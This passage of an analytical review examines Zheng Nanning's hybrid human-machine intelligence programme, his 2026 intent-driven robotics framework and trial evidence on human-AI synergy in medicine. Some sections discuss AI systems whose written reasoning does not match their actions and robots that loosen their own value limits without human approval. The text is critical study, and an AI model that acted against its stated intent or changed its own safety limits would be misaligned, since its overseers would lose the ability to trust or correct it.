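The network then combines the records' contents in those proportions. If three records score 3, 1 and 0, the first receives 84% of the weight, so it contributes most of the answer, but the others still contribute a little. Because the network searches by similarity, it can still find the right record from a partial or slightly wrong cue.

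In June 2017, four months after the survey, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models. The survey could hardly have covered it. The transformer's attention step uses essentially this formula to determine which earlier words matter for the next one. The most successful AI systems of the following years therefore contained a form of associative memory, although nobody had to copy it from the brain.

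The survey also calls for knowledge evolution, in which a system's knowledge keeps changing with experience. Attention doesn't provide this, since its memory covers only the text the model is processing. A language model's weights normally stay fixed until its developers train it again. Developers can attach a searchable store of notes, which comes closer to knowledge evolution, but adding a note is different from improving how well the model uses it.

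Other researchers at Zheng Nanning's university still see memory as a major gap. In *Machine Memory Intelligence*, Qinghua Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose systems with humanlike associative representation and continual learning, which they hope will overcome the limits of large models and carry AI from "weak to strong". Qinghua Zheng is a different person from Zheng Nanning, so the paper is not evidence of Zheng Nanning's own opinion. But it shows that some of his colleagues still support the survey's line of thought after several years of rapid progress by large models.

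### What became of machine intuition

The group's closest attempt to implement this theory, a driving network that Chen and colleagues built around a cognitive map, came in the same month as the survey. In their system, the map is a structured description of lanes, obstacles, the car's state and its navigation instructions. This is concrete enough to program, but much narrower than the internal model of the world that the survey describes.

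Five years later, Jianru Xue, one of the survey's co-authors, led a special feature on the programme in the journal that had published the survey. In their editorial, *Human‒machine augmented intelligence*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2022) keep both forms from 2017 and report a growing amount of work on causal models, intuitive reasoning models and associative memories in the form of deep neural networks. In 2017 all three were supposed to supply what deep learning lacked, but by 2022 researchers were using deep learning to build them.

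None of the three papers Xue and colleagues selected builds machine intuition. One proposes a process for people and machines to manage complex systems together, using electric power dispatch as its example. Another uses personality traits to improve the recognition of emotions from brain signals, and its method outperformed existing ones on people it had not been trained on. The third uses a network with a memory to supervise a team of robots, so that people don't have to intervene repeatedly, and this network coordinated people and robots better than the alternatives on several benchmarks. These results measure how well people and machines work together or how well a machine recognises emotions. They don't test whether a system reasons better with an intuition module than without one, as Gao and colleagues did.

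The idea still appears in *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a book chapter from Xi'an Jiaotong and Zhejiang universities, which renames the second form "brain-inspired" and lists "Intuitive AI" among its keywords. Its abstract presents hybrid-augmented intelligence as a trustworthy way to develop AI. That is easier to accept for systems with a person in the loop, because a machine that copied human intuition well would probably copy some of its mistakes too, perhaps with nobody there to catch them.

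Researchers elsewhere have said more openly how much of this is metaphor. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes a program for solving visual puzzles, using the psychological theory that the mind has a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. On this theory, System 1 resembles a large associative memory tuned by evolution and experience. But the paper calls these comparisons metaphors and treats both systems as fictitious agents that help to describe the mind. Gao and colleagues likewise say they use ideas from neuroscience only as a vocabulary for design and make no claim about biological mechanisms.

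The survey's proposals can be sorted by whether the computer program would change if the references to the brain were removed. The policy network, the tree search, the memory formula and gradient descent would all stay exactly the same, so these are algorithms, and the brain is at most the source of the idea. But the six components and the three steps of intuition would have almost no content without psychology, because Zheng and his co-authors describe human thinking there without saying how to compute it.

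### Whether large models need these parts

Zheng's programme is based on the assumption that engineers will have to build intuition, causal understanding and memory into machines. This has become less plausible because large models have developed some of these abilities through training alone.

*Bongard* (2026), a paper on training intuition across many tasks, cites two cases. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on chess positions, and it could play at grandmaster level without looking ahead. Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This representation served some of the functions of a cognitive map, although nobody had built one into the network.

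The chess result is a slightly weaker objection to Zheng than it looks, because the network learned from positions that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, had already evaluated by searching. Its training data therefore depended on explicit reasoning. Still, the finished player needed only one network and no separate reasoning module.

The boundary between intuition and reasoning may also be less clear inside a network than the survey's reading of AlphaGo suggests. Guez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, played better when given extra computation steps at the start, and concluded that it was planning internally. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) sets a stricter standard of evidence. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while search means producing several plans, predicting how each would turn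 out, and choosing the best, so a network could have a plan without searching for it. But if some networks learn to search, an engineer who builds a separate search module may be duplicating something that training can provide.

There is similar evidence for concepts. Bela reported in the South China Morning Post in June 2025 that Chinese researchers had found large language models spontaneously forming a humanlike system for understanding and sorting natural objects. This counts against the idea that humanlike concepts require a component modelled on the brain, though it doesn't prove that the models understand objects as people do.

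Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences publicized a brain-inspired network that forms concepts from raw sights and sounds. The academy said that large language models, by contrast, depend on existing text and cannot create new concepts from experience. This is probably too strong a claim about AI in 2026, since developers now train many leading models on images and sound as well as text. The new network shows that a brain-inspired design can form concepts, but showing that such a design is necessary would require comparing it with a general model trained on the same sights and sounds.

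Tests of common sense support Zheng somewhat better. In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues wrote a program that generates short stories about physical and social situations, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering published questions. They gave the questions to 147 people and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. The people generally did better, even though o3-mini is designed to reason before it answers. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the result shows a weakness of large models in about 2025, but not that the weakness is permanent. *INTUIT* also tests everyday physical and social reasoning in general, and inferring causes is only part of that.

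The best argument for copying the brain is robustness, meaning how well a system works under noise, damage or unfamiliar conditions. In January 2026 a team from Tsinghua and Beijing Normal universities published a network modelled on the pathway that primates use to see movement, and used brain scans of human experts to guide its design. According to NetEase's *清华/北师大团队PNAS:灵长类大脑启发下的视觉决策神经网络计算*, it withstood noise and damage far better than a similar conventional network. Removing the biology would have changed the program. But judging movement is a narrow task, and the network was not compared with a large general model. Large models may become robust simply by training on more varied data.

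On balance, large models have seriously weakened the claim that machines need purpose-built modules to show intuition or use concepts. They have done less to weaken the claim that such modules can make a system more reliable or efficient, which the results of Gao and colleagues and of the primate-based network support. Zheng's list therefore holds up better as a set of abilities a general AI would need than as a set of parts engineers must build. Someone who thinks intuition and causal reasoning require a breakthrough in brain science will also expect general AI to take longer than someone who thinks they may emerge from further training.

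A machine's intuition will be hard to supervise, however the machine acquires it. *Bongard* notes that an intuitive judgement can draw on a whole pattern whose important features are hard to list. The paper cites experiments by Wilson and Schooler in which people asked to analyse the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts afterwards. So asking for reasons can make a judgement worse, and the reasons given may not be the ones that produced it. A person approving a machine's "Go sense" would face the same difficulty, because she could see which move it preferred and how strongly, but not which features of the position led to that preference.

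## Explicit intent as a means of control: his 2026 review

Zheng (2026), in *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence*, proposes that robots keep an explicit record of their purpose, which people can read and change. A person who can't follow a machine's intuition may then still be able to check its purpose. Zheng is the only author of the review, published in *National Science Review* in August 2026, so it is better evidence of his own views than the jointly written 2017 survey. He reports no experiments of his own, and he proposes the framework as a way to organize techniques that mostly come from other groups.

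He objects that most robots that learn have no stated purpose. They follow correlations in their training data, and their makers' goals are only implicit in a reward score, a set of examples or a prompt. A robot that treats a job as a chain of steps can then accumulate small errors until its actions no longer make sense as a whole. One that optimizes only the end result may reach it unsafely or unethically, and one that runs on a language model can drift from its prompt during a long job.

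*From Language to Drives* (2026), by a separate group, similarly argues that training on human feedback shapes what a model does but does not necessarily give it a purpose that anyone can inspect. This criticism is already a little dated for some robots, since several recent models write a plan in words before they move, but Zheng wants more than a written plan.

### What an intent contains

Zheng defines an intent as an "explicit and revisable cognitive commitment". It combines a desired future state with the assumptions behind it, the expected causes and effects, the limits on how to act and the values to respect. If a robot is told to clear the table, that instruction is a task and an empty table is the goal. An intent would add that the family has finished eating and wants the space, which gives the robot a reason to stop if someone is still eating.

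*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces the notion of commitment to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that an intention differs from a desire because it limits what a person later reconsiders. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives another rule from this tradition, that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. This is reasonable for people, but it could leave a gap in a robot's record. A robot clearing a table may move someone's pills as a side effect, and a record of its intent might omit this. Zheng closes part of the gap by attaching limits and values to the intent.

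He also wants intents to be verifiable, so that people or software can check them before and during action. This is the least developed part of the definition. He gives no format for writing an intent down and no test of whether one is complete, and he proposes machine-checkable "intent contracts" as future work.

### The four layers at a kitchen table

Zheng's own example is a robot making a banana milkshake. In another, made up here for illustration, someone tells a household robot to clear a table that holds dirty plates, a half-finished meal and an open packet of pills.

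Semantic grounding connects words and internal symbols to things in the room. The robot identifies the plates, the food and the packet, and works out what it can do with each. It keeps testing these links as it acts, so if a cup weighs more than expected, the robot may discover that it is half full. *Embodied Intelligence*, a 2025 strategy paper by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, likewise emphasizes continuous learning from perception, decision and action.

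Concept generation and learning turns experience of particular things into general knowledge. A useful concept of medicine includes what the packet looks like, that somebody may need the pills at a fixed time, and that water would ruin them. Zheng links such concepts into a world model of the spatial, temporal and causal relations between things.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show formally that a system can systematically misjudge what people value if it neglects the concepts those people are using, which is a good reason to settle concepts before values. For example, a robot with no concept of medicine might see a woman leave her pills on the table every day and infer that she doesn't mind clutter.

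Intent modelling turns the instruction into a hierarchy of commitments. Slow-changing aims, such as keeping the household safe, are at the top. The present task comes next, followed by its sub-intents, which are to take the dirty plates to the sink, cover the meal and leave the pills. The robot also ranks objects by how much they matter to the task, so a small, dull packet can outrank a bright bowl. If the diner comes back and sits down, the robot undoes one sub-intent and replaces it with another.

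Value alignment determines whether the robot may pursue an intent. Each intent has its own limits, such as "finish in ten minutes", while the value layer holds rules about safety, law, ethics and human preferences that apply to every task. When an intent conflicts with these rules, the value layer takes priority and can reject, revise or suspend the intent or require a person to confirm it. Here it would probably make the robot ask before touching the medicine.

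Zheng leaves some doubt about how firm these rules are. He describes values as partly competing quantities that the system can trade off, and he recommends constrained Markov decision processes, a standard method in which the robot tries to

maximize E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ is the reward at each step, cₜ is the harm and d is the harm allowed. The limit applies to the average. If losing someone's pills counts as a harm of 1 and d is 0.01 per table, a robot that loses them once in every hundred tables is within the rules. Zheng does treat certain limits as absolute, such as restricted airspace for drones, but he offers no general way to decide which values a machine may trade.

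### Seven places where an intent can fail

Between the instruction and the movement, Zheng identifies seven points where systems repeatedly break down, and he collects techniques for each.

| Point | What can go wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the intent | The robot attaches the instruction to the wrong objects or limits | An editable record linking the words to the scene |
| Prior knowledge and intuition | A plausible assumption outweighs what the sensors show | Rules that let sensor evidence override assumptions |
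| Prediction and planning | The steps sound sensible but are physically impossible, or the movements drift from the intent | Cross-checks between the plan, the path and the predicted result |
| Interaction with people | The robot silently settles on a doubtful interpretation | Clarifying questions and a display of what it plans to do |
| Coordination between machines | Robots pursue incompatible goals or collide | Early detection of conflicts and renegotiation |
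| Safety | A movement is dangerous even though the plan looked acceptable | A monitor that blocks the movement and sends it back to planning |
| Learning during use | New skills overwrite old ones or weaken safety | Tests of retention and safety as well as success |

Because the points depend on each other, errors can spread between layers, which Zheng lists as one of the framework's limitations. The value layer evaluates a description produced by the lower layers, so it can protect medicine only if they have recognized it as medicine. He also acknowledges that explicit intents take memory and computing time, which may not be worthwhile for short or simple tasks.

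### From correcting answers to setting purposes

The 2017 design had the system pass low-confidence answers to a person, whereas in the 2026 design a person sets a purpose and can revise it, and the machine makes many decisions between these interventions. Each intervention therefore affects more of what the machine does, but people may intervene far less often.

The newer design could let users catch some errors that the older one would have missed. Suppose the robot is wrongly confident that the pill packet is empty. Under the 2017 design, it would have acted without human review. If the robot displayed "throw away the empty packet", its owner would have a chance to object, however confident the robot was. This works only if the display is that detailed and someone reads it, and approving every object could take the owner as much effort as clearing the table herself. The intent layer still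 uses confidence scores to help choose which intents to pursue, and Zheng expects users to review uncertain plans in particular.

The applications Zheng describes show how much autonomy he would grant machines. The review does not require a person to always be part of the system, as the survey's Definition 1 did. Robots building a lunar base would divide the work among themselves, reassign tasks and replan when power ran short, with patchy communications and delayed human oversight. Zheng calls intent-driven autonomy "essential" there. People would set the purposes and limits beforehand, and the machines would generate, rank and abandon the sub-intents.

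He reserves the role of "final arbiters" of value judgements for people, who supervise the system, correct it and shape what it counts as acceptable. He also wants the system to be corrigible, meaning that it stays responsive to human intervention, and to keep operations running. These demands conflict if the intervention is an order to stop.

A more serious gap is that Zheng does not require anyone to approve changes to the limits. He wants the system to update its value weights and thresholds in response to outcomes as well as human interventions. A robot that had cleared fifty tables without drawing a complaint might then stop asking about medicine. This arrangement is looser than the complete human control he called for in 2016.

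### When the stated intent leaves something out

Zheng expects instructions to be incomplete. His main answers are that the robot should ask questions, revise the intent as it learns more, and infer values that nobody has stated. For the last of these he names inverse reward design, although the paper he cites covers a different technique. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017, and it treats a stated aim as evidence about the true one:

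P(true aim | stated aim) ∝ P(stated aim | true aim, expected situation) × P(true aim)

If the speaker was picturing dirty plates, she would have said "clear the table" whether or not she cared about medicine. Her words therefore don't show that the pills are unimportant, and the robot should be careful with them.

Zheng's review appeared in a special topic whose editorial, *Embodied artificial intelligence* (Ding, Zhu and Yuan, 2026), adds that a robot often has to act before it can know what a command requires. An order to inspect a damaged roof, for example, raises questions that the robot can answer only by taking measurements. Ding, Zhu and Yuan also want robots to check their understanding before they change anything, because nobody can take back a physical action.

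Asking about everything would make the robot useless, so it needs some way to tell when a question is worthwhile. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, use a measure from decision theory that fits this problem. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the packet is empty. Binning an empty packet is worth 1, binning pills costs 20, and leaving the packet alone is worth 0. Then

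- binning it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 on average;
- leaving it is worth 0;
- finding out first, and binning it only if it is empty, is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

The answer to a question is worth 0.8, so the robot should ask the question if the disutility of interrupting is below 0.8. But if the robot's model left out the possibility that the packet contains pills, it would estimate the answer's value as zero. The calculation covers only uncertainties already in the model, and an intent is often incomplete because nobody thought of the relevant possibility.

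In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested how driving models respond to hazards nobody had mentioned, such as fires and falling cyclists, by adding them to 66 real road scenes with an image generator. Their best model responded appropriately in its written reasoning in 18.2% of scenes and in its planned path in 31.8%. Both were appropriate and matched each other in 7.6%, or about five scenes, compared with about three for the strongest rival. The models had never trained on generated images, so these figures don't measure how well they drive, but they suggest that a model's stated reasons can omit the most important thing in view.

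### When the machine does something else

Even a complete intent is of little use if the machine doesn't act on it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies robot models that generate a written plan before moving. In one case the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were all correct, and most failures came from the movements.

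Driving models have the same problem. Foutter and colleagues describe a model that wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, then planned to speed up. They checked whether each model's description of the scene, justification, decision and path were consistent with one another. The starting model passed every check in 27.7% of cases on German roads. Training it to copy expert drivers' paths raised this to 43.4%, and adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4%, though path error was about 4% larger than with path training alone. Google's Gemini both judged the results and labelled the data behind the reward, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

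Consistency between the stated reason and the action doesn't prove that the reason produced the action, because a model could choose the car's path in some other way and write a matching explanation. The better test is to change the statement and see whether the action changes to match. For example, if someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right.

Okcu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which had to fetch a key and pass through a door on a grid. In three failures they examined, the model correctly wrote that a wall blocked its way, then moved into it anyway. Its choice of move typically settled about halfway through its written reasoning, and nearly always before the text stated a decision, so the statement partly reported a choice already made. But when they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the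 model's choice followed the inserted text. This is encouraging for Zheng's design, which depends on changes to the record changing the behaviour.

Having a model reason longer about its values is a less promising remedy. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four language models which values their advice should encourage, then compared the answers with the advice they gave. In three of the four, the match was worse when the model reasoned before giving advice. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.453 to 0.415, where random answers would score 0.303. The three were older or small models, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly. Checking and rewriting the final reply worked better than repairing the reasoning.

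Wu and colleagues also check movements just before the robot carries them out. Their system generates ten possible sequences of movements, simulates each one, and carries out the first whose result matches the written plan. It succeeded on 94–97% of familiar tasks. With a new background and camera angle, it succeeded on only 45%, still well above the alternatives. The predictions came from the same simulator in which the robot was working, and a robot in a real kitchen would have to rely on a less accurate model. The method also fails if none of the ten sequences would work.

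Zheng's answer to this problem lies mostly in his safety techniques, which act on the movement whatever the robot's stated intent. One is the control barrier function. Let h be the distance between the robot's hand and a forbidden zone around the pills. The controller permits only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α set to 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 20 cm per second when it is 10 cm from the zone, but at only 2 cm per second at 1 cm, so it never enters. Zheng concedes that strong guarantees usually hold only for restricted models and limited periods. Someone also has to put the zone around the right object.

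## Experiments on whether people and machines do better together

Zheng argues for keeping a person in the loop partly on the grounds that a person and a machine together outperform either one alone, which the 2017 survey writes as 1 + 1 > 2. Experiments can test this claim, but Zheng and his co-authors report none, so the evidence has to come from other researchers. The 2026 book chapter *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* includes the claim in its definition of a collaborative system, which it describes as "stronger than human or machine alone". This makes the claim true by definition, but doesn't show how many real combinations of people and machines would meet that definition.

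People often confuse two ways of testing whether humans and machines do better together. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI system 85%, and the doctor using the AI 80%. The AI has helped the doctor, but it would have made five fewer mistakes per hundred cases on its own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use the term "human augmentation" for a combination that beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both the person and the machine. Zheng's claim is about synergy, so an experiment can support it only if it also measures how the AI performs alone.

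### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. Vaccaro and colleagues published theirs in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From these they took 370 effect sizes, using a measure called Hedges' g:

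g = (mean score of the combination − mean score of the baseline) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

| What the combination had to beat | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
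| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, there was augmentation but no synergy. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them had better results in creation tasks, which involved producing open-ended content such as text or images. The difference between the two kinds of task was larger than chance would explain, but with only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, the average effect there could still be zero.

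The last two rows matter most for Zheng. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, synergy depends on a human advantage that disappears as the machine improves.

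Most of these experiments used older systems that sorted things into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. The loss may also have been fading. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

### What newer models changed

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Some of their starting papers came from reviews of education, software engineering, creative work, office productivity and medicine, so the result covers much more than doctors.

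People using AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so collaboration has not clearly become worse, but it has not improved as hoped either. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

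Medicine has the most detailed trials. In an early one by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) relies on that trial to conclude that AI helps doctors detect things in images but not reason about open-ended cases. In later trials, however, AI improved doctors' reasoning about such cases a good deal.

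Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues randomly assigned 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5 (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2026), 70 clinicians and an AI first made separate diagnoses. The AI then wrote a synthesis showing where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed.

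In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatologists answer questions alone and then again after seeing an answer with cited sources from a system called CORA. They highlight the doctors' improvement, but their counts also show that CORA alone would have been right in 644 of 736 decisions. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared physicians, AI and the two together on five cases, using a quality score instead of a percentage.

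| Experiment | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* | 28.97 points | 33.62 points | 33.80 points |

In every row, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but no better than the AI alone. The first figure in the second row is for doctors who saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, and the second is for doctors who saw it before. Chance might explain the difference between either figure and the AI's 90%, as well as the tiny gap in the last row, so these two results are best read as ties. In the kidney trial, people working with the AI did clearly worse than the AI alone.

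Reviews of medical trials provide weaker evidence than their titles suggest. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a modest improvement (g = 0.20), but this measures only augmentation, meaning whether physicians do better with an LLM than without one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, could pool only two studies on accuracy, and their estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with both large harm and large benefit. Where studies had tested AI alone, adding a clinician did not reliably improve on it.

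Even when the AI worked alone, it used written cases for which somebody had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided what was worth recording. This is one reason not to read the right-hand column as a case for dismissing doctors. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models and found only 19 prospective randomized trials that used data from real patients.

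The best support for 1 + 1 > 2 comes from pooling separate opinions. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out. But the best results came from combining several people with several models, which is expensive for a hospital already short of doctors.

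### Trusting the machine too much or too little

If people and machines make different mistakes, a doctor who sees an AI's answer should in principle be able to do better than either would alone. To do so, she has to be able to tell which of them is right when they disagree. She can err by accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

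A little algebra shows how much each one costs. Let m be the number of cases that only the machine would get right, and h the number that only the person would get right. Let a be the share of the m cases in which she accepts the machine's correct answer, and r the share of the h cases in which she keeps her own. Then

- gain over the person alone = a·m − (1 − r)·h
- gain over the machine alone = r·h − (1 − a)·m

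In the skin study, m was 171 and h was 48. The doctors accepted CORA's correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases and kept their own in 31 of the 48. Compared with working alone, they gained 110 correct answers and lost 17. Compared with CORA alone, they gained 31 and lost 61. They also changed six right answers to wrong ones when CORA had agreed with them, which the formula leaves out. To match CORA while resisting bad advice at the same rate, they would have had to accept about 82% of its good advice, but they accepted 64%.

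This helps explain the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. When the machine is much better than the person, m is large and h is small, so she loses more by rejecting even a modest share of its good advice than she gains by correcting its mistakes. She would have to accept nearly all the good advice to break even, and would then add very little.

Under-reliance was the larger problem in the kidney trial. GPT-5 offered the right diagnosis in 178 cases where the clinician had started with a wrong one, and clinicians corrected only 85 of them. Incorrect suggestions led clinicians to abandon only one of the 69 answers that had been right at first. But those 69 apparently include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the result overstates how well clinicians resisted bad advice.

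Over-reliance depends on how convincing a wrong answer looks. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so a plausible wrong answer may have made its sources look better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a firmer result from a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

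Help from an AI can also make people surer of their mistakes. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 76 physicians. Those with access to both a specialized model and the internet diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly, compared with 28.0% for those with the internet alone. But physicians were highly confident in 65.9% of the wrong answers they gave with the model, compared with 27.1% without it. Confident errors therefore rose from about 20% of all cases to about 33%, even though total errors fell. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

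People may get better at judging when to trust an AI if they find out how their decisions turned out, because they need to see when its advice was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with synergy in studies that told participants whether they had been right, and with losses in studies that did not. This finding is tentative because the experiments also varied in other ways.

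### Advice on every case or only on some

In most of these experiments, the AI advised on every case and a person made the final choice. Zheng's loop gives people only the cases where the machine has low confidence. This removes most of their opportunities to overrule the machine when it is right, but it also prevents them from catching mistakes it makes with high confidence.

Passing selected cases to people should work better when the machine is stronger overall but its confidence score identifies cases where people do better, as in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment. Showing people the machine's advice on every case makes more sense when people are stronger overall, as with the bird pictures. Neither arrangement is likely to produce synergy when the machine is stronger and its score is uninformative, which was roughly the situation Xu and colleagues faced with GPT-5-mini.

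There is little direct evidence on this. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with more synergy. They call the finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Dividing a task into parts also differs somewhat from dividing up cases. A better test would give the same reviewers the same model, randomly assign whether they get advice on every case or take over only the doubtful ones, and also measure how the AI performs alone.

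In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, software scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to Sánchez, the trial covered 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it can't show that radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone, but it is strong evidence that using AI to direct radiologists' attention can save labour without missing more cancers.

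The person can also inform the machine before it answers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 75% by itself and about 96% with input from an expert clinician. Part of that gain may have come from the model repeating what the expert already knew. As the title indicates, a clinician's input can also steer a model towards harmful advice.

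### Keeping a person for other reasons

A defender of hybrid systems can accept these results and still want a person to decide, because somebody has to answer for a decision and many decisions depend on what people value as well as on the facts. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that augmentation is a sensible aim where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. This is a good reply, but it means giving up the claim that 1 + 1 > 2. The person becomes a safeguard that may reduce accuracy, and on the kidney cases there would be about 20 fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred.

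It is uncertain whether a human decision-maker improves accountability. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review, lists clearer boundaries of accountability among the advantages of combining people and machines. Sánchez, by contrast, writes that an identifiable doctor is accountable for a decision made without software, but that responsibility spreads among developers, hospitals and users once software takes part. Researchers could investigate this by following complaints about wrong decisions in hospitals that require a doctor to approve what the software recommends and in hospitals that let the software decide. They would need to record whether anyone explained the decision, accepted responsibility and compensated the patient.

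A safeguard also has to keep working after the software has been reliable for years. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of colonoscopies in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared results before and after the change, so something else may have caused the fall. A hospital could test vigilance more directly by planting a few wrong AI recommendations in routine work, with a second check to protect patients, and counting how many its doctors caught.

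Testing value judgement needs a different kind of experiment, because nearly all of these trials mark answers against a key. A fairer test would use choices between medically reasonable treatments, such as one that prolongs life and one with milder side effects. Researchers could see whether a doctor, an AI or the two together most often chose the treatment the patient would have wanted if fully informed. If the AI alone did best, the defender could no longer say that people are needed because they judge values better. Some patients would probably still want a person to make the decision.

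## Self-driving cars as the test of the programme

Zheng's group has built and tested driving systems as well as written about them. Driving is also a harder test of human control than medicine, because a driver may have only seconds to correct a mistake, while a doctor can take time over a doubtful scan.

### From warnings to shared control

Zheng's early work on cars left the driving to people. *Toward Intelligent Driver-Assistance and Safely Warning Systems* (2004), written with Wang Feiyue and others, describes a computing platform for testing car electronics. The aim was to assist drivers and warn them of danger. The project belonged to a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the design was not Zheng's alone. The platform covered the car's movements, its sensors, and "virtual sensors", programs that estimate something no instrument measures directly. If the software failed, the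 driver might get a false alarm or no warning, but she would still be watching the road and steering.

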